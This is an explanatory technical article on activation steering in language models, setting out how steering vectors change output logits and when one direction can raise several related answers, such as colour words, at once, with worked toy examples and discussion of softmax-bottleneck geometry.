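# Steering directions that raise several related answers at once, and what they show about how language models represent concepts

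## Activations, output scores and steering

A steering direction is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it runs, to change the text it produces. A single direction sometimes makes several related answers more likely at once, such as two colours or two numbers. This effect interests researchers because it is relevant to how a model stores concepts. A model might have a separate representation for each specific concept (blue, red), a shared representation for the whole group (colour), or an arrangement with the group's members as points along a continuous curve.

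The subject has no founding paper. The evidence is spread across work on steering, the geometry of the output layer, single neurons and methods for decomposing a model's internal state, and much of it bears on the question only indirectly. All of this work uses the same few basic concepts.

### From a prompt to a probability

Given the prompt "My favourite colour is", a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) divides this computation into five steps. First, a tokeniser splits the text into tokens and replaces each with an identity number, so "cat" might become 1777. The model then uses each number to look up a vector, an ordered list of numbers set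 during training, and adds information about the token's position in the sequence. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much early steering work, each vector has 1,600 entries.

The third step passes the vectors, one for each position in the prompt, through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is an activation. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "is" can come to encode that the sentence is about a colour. The feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, what one layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

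The fourth step uses only the vector at the last position, the one above "is". Call it $h$. (Most models rescale the vector to a standard size just before this point, and $h$ here means the rescaled vector.) For every token $y$ in the vocabulary the model also keeps an unembedding vector $w_y$ of the same length as $h$. The token's raw score, its logit, is the dot product of the two:

$$\text{logit}(y) = w_y \cdot h$$

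To take a dot product, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The result is large when the lists tend to be large in the same places with the same sign, zero when the vectors are perpendicular, and negative when they point in opposing directions. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(y) = \frac{e^{\,w_y \cdot h}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\,w_{y'} \cdot h}}$$

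Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, and "blue" had a logit of 5, "red" 4 and "Tuesday" 0. Softmax would give them probabilities of 72.7%, 26.8% and 0.5%. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave these probabilities the same, because they depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, whatever the other logits are. The model then picks either the most probable token or a random one drawn according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

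### Comparing two directions

The dot product of two vectors depends on their lengths as well as on how closely their directions match. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product by both lengths, giving a number between −1 and 1. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and a length of 5 each, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, which means they point in nearly the same direction. The vectors (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0.

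Papers on the geometry of language models rely heavily on the cosine between unembedding vectors, but a model's output probabilities do not determine it. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that one can transform all the unembedding vectors and apply a compensating transformation to $h$ without changing any probability. For example, if two tokens have the unembedding vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), their cosine is 0. Tripling the first entry of every unembedding vector and dividing the first entry of $h$ by three leaves every logit unchanged, but the two vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine rises to 0.8. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it does not favour one set of cosines over the other.

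Park and colleagues propose a different measure, the causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently have perpendicular directions. Gender and language can vary independently, for example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. In experiments on LLaMA-2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, they estimated such a measure from how the unembedding vectors are spread across the vocabulary. They concede that their conditions allow a family of measures and that they have no principle for choosing among them.

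Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a vector added to an activation is a different mathematical object from a vector multiplied with an activation to get a score. A computer stores both as lists of the same length, but under a change of coordinates like the one above, one stretches where the other shrinks. Steering vectors are added and unembedding vectors are multiplied, so the best vector for reading "blue" off an activation is not automatically the best one for writing it in.

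### Adding a vector

Steering replaces an activation $h$ with

$$h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the steering direction and $\alpha$ is a number that sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way. If $h$ is the final vector, the effect on the output follows from the logit formula: each token's logit changes by exactly $\alpha\,(w_y \cdot v)$. Return to the three-token vocabulary and take a $v$ whose dot product is 2 with the vector for "Tuesday" and 0 with the vectors for the two colours. At strength 2 the logit of "Tuesday" rises from 0 to 4. The probabilities become 57.6% for "blue" and 21.2% each for "red" and "Tuesday". Both colours have lost probability although their logits have not moved, and "blue" is still 2.7 times as likely as "red". A fall in probability is thus no sign that a direction acts against a word, and logits relative to other logits are the safer thing to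 measure.

Researchers mostly add $v$ in the middle of the network, where the simple formula no longer holds because the remaining layers process the altered activation nonlinearly. They therefore have to measure which logits move and by how much. The effect can still follow a simple pattern. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it answered yes-or-no questions about whether it would endorse a statement typical of some persona. They modelled steering as a shift in the log-odds of the persona, proportional to the steering strength $\alpha$ and added to the contribution of the examples in the prompt. For strengths not used in fitting, the predicted probabilities correlated with the observed ones at 0.98 on average. A shift in log-odds gives an S-shaped curve in probability,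 so a small increase in $\alpha$ has a large effect when the probability is near 0.5 and little effect when it is near 0 or 1.

The simplest recipe for $v$ needs no training. Collect one set of prompts that show the concept and another set that do not, run the model on both, record the activation at the last token of each prompt in a chosen layer, and subtract the averages:

$$v = \text{mean activation on the first set} - \text{mean activation on the second set}$$

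This is the difference of means. Whatever the two sets have in common, such as sentence form or general subject, tends to cancel in the subtraction, so the choice of the second set matters as much as the choice of the first. If the first set is about blue things and the second about red things, anything in the activations that represents colour in general will mostly disappear from $v$. It is more likely to remain if the second set never mentions colour.

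The method grew out of an even cruder one. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) used a single pair of prompts instead of two sets. One demonstration subtracted the activations for "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from those for "I talk about weddings constantly" and added the difference while GPT-2-XL continued the sentence "I went up to my friend and said". The model wrote a refusal to help without the addition, but with it the speaker told the friend about an episode of a wedding show. The method was sensitive to the strength of the addition, and the same pair produced broken sentences at a strength of 100.

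For their measurements, Turner and colleagues used a simpler vector, the activation for "weddings" minus that for a blank space. They injected it at one layer after another and checked whether the continuation contained a wedding-related word. At the best layer more than 90% did, compared with about 2% without steering, though a single word was enough to pass this test. A second check is more informative about shared directions. They compared the probability of each token with and without the vector over a sample of 500 web documents. The tokens that gained most were mainly wedding-related, so a vector made from one word had raised many related words. They did not test whether "bride" and "groom" rose by similar amounts, or whether a direction could have raised one without the other.

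To test whether such a vector merely adds an extra word to the prompt, the team took the difference between the "Anger" and "Calm" vectors straight from the lookup table, before any layer had processed them, and added it at layer 20. The text became hardly any angrier, whereas the difference recorded at layer 20 had a strong effect. Most of the steering vector's effect must have come from the processing in between.

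Averaging over many prompts makes the method less dependent on the wording of any one pair, but it can still be unreliable. On 36 sets of questions about a chat model's behaviour and personality, Braun found that difference-of-means vectors worked more reliably when the differences for individual pairs pointed in similar directions. When those directions varied widely, the average represented each of them poorly.

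### Two hypotheses about directions

Bigelow and colleagues write that it is not precisely clear why adding a fixed vector works. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. The more French a text is, the further its activation lies along the direction for "French", and adding that direction makes the output more French. The idea goes back to word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which every feature that a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. Several studies have reported counterexamples to the strong version, including days of the week that lie on a circle. The weak version is almost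 impossible to refute, because it allows for features that are not directions, and any counterexample can be counted as one of them.

Lee and colleagues would therefore tie each claim to one model, layer, feature and dataset, and would ask separately whether the information is present and whether the model uses it. A small network trained on records of the board game Othello shows how much results can depend on the choice of feature. Linear probes, classifiers that take a weighted sum of an activation's entries, scored only 62–75% at telling black stones from white ones, but 99% at telling the player's own stones from the opponent's. The survey also notes that the mathematical arguments for linear directions, including those of Park and colleagues, apply only to the final layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest directions and the most effective steering in the middle of the network.

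The superposition hypothesis holds that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. A space of 1,600 dimensions has room for exactly 1,600 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model that writes about everything from weddings to tax law presumably needs more concepts than that. The overlaps can be small, since two directions drawn at random in 1,600 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.025 in magnitude. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data and found that they stored more features than they had dimensions when each feature occurred only rarely. This caused interference, meaning that a reading of one feature picks up a little of the others. The evidence for large language models is less direct. Many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things,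 which superposition would explain, but *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* rightly treats this as suggestive evidence rather than proof. If the hypothesis holds, a small overlap between two concepts may come from crowding and have nothing to do with their meaning. A cosine near zero also doesn't show that training has pushed two concepts apart, because random directions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

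A sparse autoencoder is trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large set, called a dictionary, each multiplied by its own coefficient. One such dictionary, for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, contained a vector for the Golden Gate Bridge, and raising its coefficient made the model write more about the bridge. It remains open whether such vectors are units the model itself uses or products of the dictionary's training.

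## What it means for several answers to share a direction

The vector that Turner and colleagues made from the word "weddings" raised many wedding-related words at once. The phrase "share a direction" has no settled definition, so whether those words share one depends on how strictly one reads it. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) uses the phrase for the average difference, over many yes-or-no questions, between a model's activation after a yes and after a no. A direction that raises both "red" and "blue" needs a separate definition, because it is common to several answers to the same question rather than to many questions.

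Let $S$ be a group of related answers, such as the colour words. Let $\Delta_y(x,\alpha)$ be the change in the logit of token $y$ when a researcher adds $\alpha v$ to the activation on prompt $x$. The vector $v$ is a shared direction for $S$ if

$$\Delta_s(x,\alpha) - \Delta_o(x,\alpha) \ge m$$

for every member $s$ of the group, every plausible answer $o$ outside it, every prompt $x$ in a varied set and every strength $\alpha$ in a stated range. The margin $m$ is a positive number, say 1. In practice one would allow a small share of failures, since a few odd prompts will break almost any rule.

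The researcher has to choose the group and the margin before looking at the results. Otherwise, they could take any vector, group the two tokens whose logits it raises most, and call it a "shared direction" because it raises those two more than all the others.

An answer is plausible if it fits the prompt and the unsteered model gives it more than a negligible probability. After "My favourite colour is", hardly any words except colours are plausible, so this prompt cannot show that a vector favours colours over other things. After a prompt such as "The secret word is", numbers, days and animals are plausible too.

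If the researcher adds $v$ to the final vector, the left-hand side of the condition equals $\alpha\,(w_s - w_o)\cdot v$, which does not depend on the prompt, so testing one prompt is enough. If the researcher adds $v$ in the middle of the network, the effect can differ between prompts, so the test needs a variety of them. The range of strengths also needs an upper limit. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that as $\alpha$ grows, a transformer's logits come to depend on $v$ alone, because the rescaling before the output layer shrinks everything else. Near that point every prompt gives the same output, so agreement between prompts is no longer evidence that the answers share a direction.

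### Why relative logits

Probabilities sum to one, so the answers in a group compete for probability with each other as well as with answers outside the group. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem for synonyms. "Computer" and "PC" split the probability of a single idea, so a wrong answer with only one name can end up more probable than either. Colours that rise together also take probability from each other.

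Taimeskhanov and colleagues treated a concept as a set of tokens and analysed steering in a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. In that model, adding a difference-of-means vector with strength $\alpha$ changes the logit of token $z$ by $\alpha M(z)$, plus a constant that is the same for all tokens. $M(z)$ is the average log-probability of $z$ in contexts that show the concept minus the average in contexts that do not. It is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for every other token, so any positive $\alpha$ raises the logits of all the target tokens relative to all the others. As $\alpha$ increases, the total probability of the target tokens keeps rising, but the individual probabilities of most of them rise, peak and then fall, because the tokens with the largest $M$ end up with nearly all the probability.

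The team saw the same rise and fall of individual tokens in real language models. The most likely next tokens under a strong "joy" vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". The team selected these tokens because they had ended up near the top, so the lists are evidence that one vector can raise many related tokens at once, but not that it raises all of them.

Probability also distorts the size of an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to experiments that copy activations from one run of a model into another, note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The distortion is worse near certainty, where raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999%, a change of less than one percentage point, takes an increase of 9.22 in its logit, by the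 calculation in *Forbidden Facts* (2023).

Only differences between logits affect the output, and Heimersheim and Nanda trust those differences most. They warn that a difference can grow because the other answer's logit fell. If a vector suppresses numbers, the logit for "red" increases relative to the logit for "seven" even if the vector does not promote "red". Comparing "red" with days and animals too would reveal this, because its logit would not have increased relative to theirs.

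In a typical patching experiment, the model has to choose between two names, Mary and John, and researchers subtract one logit from the other so that anything that raises both names cancels. When they study a shared direction, they want to measure the increase common to both answers. Subtracting the logit for "blue" from the logit for "red" would remove that increase, so they need to compare each answer with words outside the group.

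Probabilities are still worth reporting because they determine what the model writes. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) uses both measures, and it includes probabilities partly to separate changes in particular answers from trends across the whole vocabulary. For tasks with many correct answers, such as any year later than a given one, *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the correct two-digit completions and subtracts the total for the incorrect ones. Such a sum measures the group's total gain, but it can rise even when a single completion accounts for the whole increase.

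### Effects that resemble sharing

A direction for a whole category differs from a direction for a pair within it. Suppose one vector adds 3 to the logit of every colour, while another adds 3 to the logits of "red" and "blue" and nothing to that of "green". The first vector is not a shared direction for "red" and "blue", because it raises "green", which is outside the pair, just as much. Researchers who claim to have found a shared direction therefore have to say which group of answers shares it. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, estimated vectors for 957 concepts of varying breadth in Google's Gemma, so both narrow and broad groups are reasonable candidates.

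A vector can appear to raise several answers together when its effects are averaged over prompts, even if it never does so on any single prompt. For example, a hypothetical vector might add 4 to "red" and nothing to "blue" after "The car she bought was", and do the reverse after "The sky that morning was". Both colours gain 2 on average, but they never rise together. Real averages also hide differences between prompts. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered two chat models on 40 sets of questions and measured the effect on each question separately. In several sets, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half the questions. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four kinds of conflict between instructions raised the overall success rate from 0.132 to 0.530, but two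 of the individual cases stayed at the minimum.

A vector that yields "red" at low strength and "blue" at high strength may or may not be a shared direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unsteered logits are 4 for "big", 2 for "red" and 0 for "blue", and that each unit of strength adds 2 to "red", 3 to "blue" and nothing to "big". The top answer is "big" at strength 0, "red" at 1.5 and "blue" at 3. The probability of "red" rises from 12% to 51% and then falls to 27%, but both colours gain on "big" at every step, so they share the direction. Another vector could produce the same sequence of answers by raising only "red" up to strength 2 and only "blue" beyond that, with the "red" logit back at its unsteered value. This second vector doesn't meet the definition of a shared direction. Because both vectors generate the same answers, they can only be told apart by the logits at each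 strength.

A reply that mentions two colours is also weak evidence that a vector raises both. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) counts steering as successful if the generated sentence contains the target word and the text does not collapse into stuttering, and *What's the plan?* (2026) reports the percentage of answers that contain a chosen noun. These tests are reasonable for a single target but misleading for a group. For example, a vector that raises only "red" might lead a model to write "Red, because blue feels cold." The model writes "blue" after "red" is already in the text, and one colour makes another more likely even without steering. The definition avoids this problem by comparing logits at one position, before the model has written either word.

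Some vectors raise unrelated words together. For example, a vector that added 3 to the scores of "red", "blue", "seven" and "otter" would not be a shared direction for colours, because it would raise "seven" and "otter" as much as the two colours. Such links are not necessarily accidents of one experiment. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) examines the proposal that particular animal and number tokens are linked in a model's output.

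A researcher can also build a combined vector on purpose, for example by adding a vector that raises only "red" to one that raises only "blue". If their effects add up, the sum satisfies the definition for the pair. But the sum is no evidence that the model groups the two colours, because the researcher put them together, so anyone who reports a shared direction should also report how they made the vector. Often the effects do not simply add up. According to *ORBIT* (2026), vectors for different traits may partly cancel, overlap or differ in length by orders of magnitude. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tried several ways of applying two trait vectors at once. Each weakened the traits by at least 15%, and one trait often dominated the other.

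### Controls

A large enough push in any direction disturbs a model's output, so researchers repeat the experiment with random vectors of equal length. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) reports this comparison for a Qwen model that answered from one of two documents. Without steering, the model used the second document in 51.5% of 200 cases. Steering raised the share to 74.7% of the cases with a clear choice, while a random vector left it between 51.0% and 52.3%.

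Comparing the effects of two steering vectors requires applying both in the same way. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a vector perpendicular to $v$ shifted the logits 27–53% less than a random vector of the same length. However, the experiment added the perpendicular vector to $v$ but replaced $v$ with the random one. Replacing $v$ with an unrelated vector of equal length moves the activation about 1.4 times as far as adding one to $v$ does. If logits respond in proportion to distance, that alone makes the perpendicular vector's effect about 29% smaller.

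The answers outside the group that are used for comparison should be about as common as those in it. *The Direction of Ignorance* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports a single output direction that encodes token frequency in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models. A steering vector that contains some of this direction will raise "red" and "blue" above "otter" because they are more common words. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes individual neurons that also push the output towards or away from common tokens.

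The frequency effect can determine a model's answer. On a word problem about sharing cookies at a party, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct left the host out of its count. The word "invited", which led to the right answer, had a probability of 16%, but a comma and "and" were both more probable. When Liu and colleagues scaled the frequency component down to 65% of its size, "invited" became the most probable next word. They speculate that subsets of the vocabulary, such as numerals, have similar directions of their own, which a model uses when it can predict the type of the next word but not the word itself. Such a direction could meet the definition for numbers, so frequency and category may be hard to separate completely.

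Asking each question in several wordings guards against effects of the prompt's format. When Tan and colleagues built their vectors, they randomised whether the letter A or B marked the target answer. The vectors still worked better when the target had one particular letter, and which letter worked better varied between sets of questions. Adding instructions to the prompt also made the vectors less effective on average.

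Testing synonyms and translations helps show whether the effect belongs to a meaning or to a particular token. If $v$ raises "red" but leaves "crimson" and the French "rouge" unchanged, it may have little to do with colour. The test for "rouge" needs a French prompt, because the word is unlikely after an English one. A vector made only from English examples may favour English words as well as colours, so it would help to use separate steering vectors for the topic and the output language, as *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* does. Rare words and translations often consist of several tokens, which complicates the scoring. In two Qwen models, *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* found an association between animals and numbers that appeared to reverse its sign when the analysis pooled numbers of different token lengths, but not when it compared numbers of the same length.

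The remaining control is to test the vector on held-out members. The researcher makes the vector from "red", "blue" and "green" and tests it on "yellow" and "purple". *Written Once, Read Differently* does something similar with questions. When it analyses a pair from one domain, it computes the shared direction from only the other three domains.

This control matters most when a researcher has found $v$ by optimisation. A vector with 1,600 entries can produce any chosen pattern of output-logit changes on up to 1,600 tokens, as long as no token's unembedding vector is a weighted sum of the others. One could therefore construct a vector that raises "red", "seven" and "otter" and nothing else on the test list. Success on the colours means little if the same procedure does as well on arbitrary groups of words. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* makes a related criticism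 of the 2024 work on categories in Gemma. It reports that the perpendicular directions the 2024 work found between levels of a hierarchy appear practically everywhere, even where they should not.

### Three imagined vectors

Suppose a researcher measured the following changes in raw logits, using prompts where either a colour or a number could be the answer. All the values are invented. The pattern was the same on every prompt and at every strength in the range, and the margin $m$ is 1.

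| | red | blue | green | seven | eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector A | +3.0 | +2.8 | +2.9 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Vector B | +2.5 | +2.4 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Vector C | +2.1 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.1 | +1.9 |

Among these five words, vector A is a shared direction for the colours, because even "blue", the colour that gained least, gained 2.7 more than "seven", the number that gained most. Vector A is not a shared direction for just "red" and "blue", because "green" gained as much as they did.

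Vector B is a shared direction for that pair, and the smallest gap between a member and an outsider is 2.3. It is not a shared direction for all the colours, because "green" lost 0.2 relative to "seven".

Vector C raised the logits of all five words by about 2, with differences of at most 0.2, so it is not a shared direction for the colours or for the numbers. Five words are too few to tell whether it raised the logits of the entire vocabulary by a similar amount, which would have almost no effect on the output, or favours some wider group that contains both colours and numbers.

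## Why the output layer ties related words together

A vector like the imagined vector A, which raises every colour and leaves the numbers unchanged, could have this effect simply because colour words have similar unembedding vectors. When a researcher adds $\alpha v$ to the final vector, each token's logit changes by $\alpha\, w_y \cdot v$, so the changes for "red" and "blue" differ by $\alpha\,(w_{\text{red}} - w_{\text{blue}}) \cdot v$. The size of that difference is at most the length of $\alpha v$ times the distance between the two unembedding vectors. If those vectors are close together, adding an $\alpha v$ of moderate length changes both logits by nearly the same amount.

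Training tends to give related words similar unembedding vectors. Whenever the next token in the training text is "red", the update moves the unembedding vector of "red" towards the model's final vector for that context and moves every other token's vector away from it, in proportion to that token's current probability. "Red" and "blue" follow many of the same contexts, so their vectors tend to become similar. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) notes that similar words end up with similar vectors, and that a word keeps the same vector in every context. The model therefore cannot move the vector of "red" away from that of "blue" only in the contexts where the difference matters.

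### A model with four words

Take a model with four-entry vectors and a vocabulary of four words:

- red: (2, 1, 0, 0)
- blue: (2, −1, 0, 0)
- seven: (0, 0, 2, 1)
- eight: (0, 0, 2, −1)

The two colours have the same first entry and differ only in the second, and their cosine is 0.6. All four logits start at 0, so each word starts with a probability of 25%. The table shows how three vectors of length 1 change the logits, with the resulting probabilities in brackets.

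| Vector added | red | blue | seven | eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | +2.00 (44.0%) | +2.00 (44.0%) | 0 (6.0%) | 0 (6.0%) |
| along (2, 1, 0, 0) | +2.24 (61.6%) | +1.34 (25.2%) | 0 (6.6%) | 0 (6.6%) |
| along (1, 2, 0, 0) | +1.79 (66.6%) | 0 (11.1%) | 0 (11.1%) | 0 (11.1%) |

The second vector points only along the unembedding vector of "red". With a margin of 1, it still qualifies as a shared direction for the two colours, because "blue" gains 1.34 on both numbers. This gain doesn't show in the probabilities, where "blue" stays at 25%.

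The third vector is a selective direction. It is perpendicular to the vector for "blue", so it raises "red" and leaves the other three logits unchanged. It raises the logit of "red" less than the second vector does but gives "red" a higher probability, because "blue" no longer rises with it. A researcher can therefore raise one colour without the other despite their similarity, but needs a longer push to get the same increase. If $c$ is the cosine between two unembedding vectors, the most effective push that leaves the second word's logit unchanged raises the first word's logit $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times as much as a push of the same length along the first word's own vector. That factor is 0.8 here and would be 0.31 for a cosine of 0.95.

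GPT-2-XL has 50,257 tokens but only 1,600 dimensions. A researcher can find a direction that raises the logit for "red" while leaving the logits for "blue", "green" and several hundred other chosen words unchanged. But a direction that raises "red" and leaves all 50,256 other logits exactly unchanged exists only if the other tokens' output vectors do not span the 1,600-dimensional space.

### The steepest way to raise one word

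Researchers who search for a steering vector by optimisation usually follow the gradient, the direction in which a small push increases the target's log-probability fastest. For "red" the log-probability is

$$\log p(\text{red}) = w_{\text{red}} \cdot h - \log \sum_y e^{\,w_y \cdot h}$$

Differentiating with respect to $h$ gives

$$\nabla_h \log p(\text{red}) = w_{\text{red}} - \sum_y p(y)\, w_y$$

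The gradient is the unembedding vector of "red" minus the probability-weighted average of all unembedding vectors, so it depends on which other words currently have high probability.

Suppose "seven" and "eight" each have a probability of 50% and the colours have almost none. The weighted average is (0, 0, 2, 0) and the gradient is (2, 1, −2, 0). Adding this gradient once raises the logit of "red" by 5 and that of "blue" by 3, and lowers the logit of each number by 4. The gradient raises "blue" although the target mentions only "red", because the most efficient entry to change is the one in which both colours differ from the numbers.

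If "red" and "blue" hold 50% each instead, the average is (2, 0, 0, 0) and the gradient is (0, 1, 0, 0). Moving along it raises "red" by 1, lowers "blue" by 1 and does not change the number words. With all four words at 25%, the gradient is (1, 1, −1, 0). Moving along this one raises "red" by 3 and "blue" by 1, and lowers the number words by 2.

The same target in the same model can thus produce a shared direction or one that sets the colours against each other. A vector optimised for "red" after "The secret word is", where numbers and animals compete, will tend to raise the other colours as well. After "My favourite colour is", where nearly all the competition comes from colours, optimisation will tend to separate "red" from its relatives. Writing $\mu$ for the weighted average, a small step along the gradient changes the log-probability of "blue" in proportion to

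$$(w_{\text{red}} - \mu) \cdot (w_{\text{blue}} - \mu)$$

Whether "blue" will gain therefore depends on whether the two words lie in similar directions from the model's current average prediction. The cosine between their raw unembedding vectors isn't enough to determine this.

### Groups that cannot rise alone

The vectors of the four words above are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, so every pattern of logit changes has a push that produces it. For example, (0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0.5) raises "red" and "seven" by 1 and leaves "blue" and "eight" unchanged. A language model has far more tokens than dimensions, so some patterns are impossible. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) states more generally that if the final vector has too few dimensions, the model cannot express the true next-word distribution in some contexts. With four words and two dimensions,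 only 12 of the 24 possible rankings of the words can occur.

Some single words can never be the most probable. If "purple" is added to the four-word model with the vector (2, 0, 0, 0), halfway between "red" and "blue", its logit is always the average of theirs, so its probability can equal theirs but never exceed both. In *Stolen Probability*, Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved the general version: if a word's vector lies inside the convex hull of the others, the smallest convex shape that contains them all, some word on the hull always has a higher probability. They then looked for such words in small models trained on Wikipedia text. In a 50-dimensional recurrent network, the 500 apparently interior words with the highest peak probabilities had an average peak of 0.004%. The corresponding average for words outside the interior set was 44.3%. Rarity can't be the whole reason, because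 a model that only counts three-word sequences gave the interior set an average peak of 20.7%.

Larger models seem largely free of this problem. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, replaced the approximate search of Demeter and colleagues with an exact one and tested 150 public models. Thirteen, all translation models, had tokens that could never rank first, and these tokens were mostly rare and noisy. None of the seven language models had any. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) used the same code on two more transformer language models and again found none, so for nearly every token, some final vector puts it first. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes how to find tokens that can never rank first from the outputs of a commercial interface, without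 the model's weights.

Pairs of words face a stricter limit. Remove one entry from the toy model, so that the same entry separates "red" from "blue" and "seven" from "eight":

- red: (2, 1, 0)
- blue: (2, −1, 0)
- seven: (0, 1, 2)
- eight: (0, −1, 2)

The vectors for "red" and "eight" now add up to (2, 0, 2), and so do those for "blue" and "seven". The four words form a parallelogram, with "red" and "eight" at opposite corners. For any final vector, the logits of "red" and "eight" have the same sum as those of "blue" and "seven", so "red" and "eight" cannot both have higher logits than the other two. "Red" and "seven" share an edge of the parallelogram, and adding (0, 1, 0) to the final vector raises both their logits and lowers the rest.

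Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, drew attention to this problem with the best-known parallelogram in the field. If

$$w_{\text{king}} + w_{\text{woman}} = w_{\text{queen}} + w_{\text{man}}$$

then no final vector can rank both "king" and "woman" above both "queen" and "man". A sentence about a jester who must bow to either the woman or the king calls for exactly that ranking. The same goes for steering. The changes in the logits of "king" and "woman" must add up to the changes for "queen" and "man", so no vector is a shared direction for "king" and "woman" when the other two words are among the outsiders. Moving the push to an earlier layer does not help, because the last step is still a dot product with the same unembedding vectors. Chang and McCallum also proved a wider result. If any set of words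 has linearly dependent vectors, all on one side of a plane through the origin, then some subset of the words cannot have positive logits that exceed the logits of all the rest.

In practice, the parallelograms are only approximate. Let $\varepsilon$ be the small vector by which the two sums differ. To raise "king" above "queen" and "woman" above "man" by a margin of $m$ each, the push must be at least $2m/|\varepsilon|$ long. For illustration, Chang and McCallum assume an error of length 0.01 and final vectors no longer than 20. A margin of 1 would then take a push of length 200, ten times the assumed maximum for final vectors.

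Chang and McCallum's experiment suggests that the constraint is much looser than this in GPT-2. They wrote ambiguous sentences around pairs of words from analogies and fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on them with its unembedding vectors frozen. One test sentence mentioned Paris and Germany and ended where the speaker names the place they prefer. The model gave "Paris" 89.3%, "France" 4.5% and "Germany" 3.3%, so "France", which the sentence never mentioned, ranked above "Germany", one of the two correct answers. If the vectors for Paris, Germany, France and Berlin formed an exact parallelogram, the probabilities of "Paris" and "Germany" would have the same product as those of "France" and "Berlin". The first product is 0.0295, but the second is at most 0.0013, because the other three words leave no more than 2.9% for "Berlin". The logits of "Paris" and "Germany" therefore sum to at least 3.1 more than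 those of "France" and "Berlin". GPT-2 had some room to rank the pair correctly and still failed, which fits Chang and McCallum's weaker explanation that a model may not learn the best final vector, or that this vector may give other words the wrong probabilities.

Comparing the two kinds of pair supports their claim better. They tested an alternative output layer that avoids the constraint by computing several final vectors and mixing the resulting distributions. On pairs from opposite corners, it reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 2.30 to 1.74. On pairs that share an edge, where the geometry poses no obstacle, it reduced perplexity only from 2.11 to 1.92. Larger models do not reliably avoid the constraint. By one measure, GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, had less linear dependence than GPT-2 Small among analogy words but more among similar words.

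It is less clear how much the general shortage of dimensions affects performance. *On the SoftMax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models* questions whether the number of independent distributions a model can produce is linked to its quality. Chang and McCallum take this as evidence that the number of dimensions alone can't explain why mixtures of distributions work better, and suggest that the geometry of particular words explains the rest.

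### Frequency, first tokens and stray words

Answers can also rise together for reasons that have little to do with their meaning, such as word frequency. Used alone as the final vector, the frequency direction that Liu and colleagues identified gives each token a probability roughly equal to its frequency in ordinary text. Adding $\delta$ times this direction therefore raises one word's logit relative to another's by roughly $\delta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. If "red" and "blue" were each 20 times as common as "otter", one unit would raise both by about 3.0 relative to "otter", and about a third of a unit would be enough for a margin of 1.

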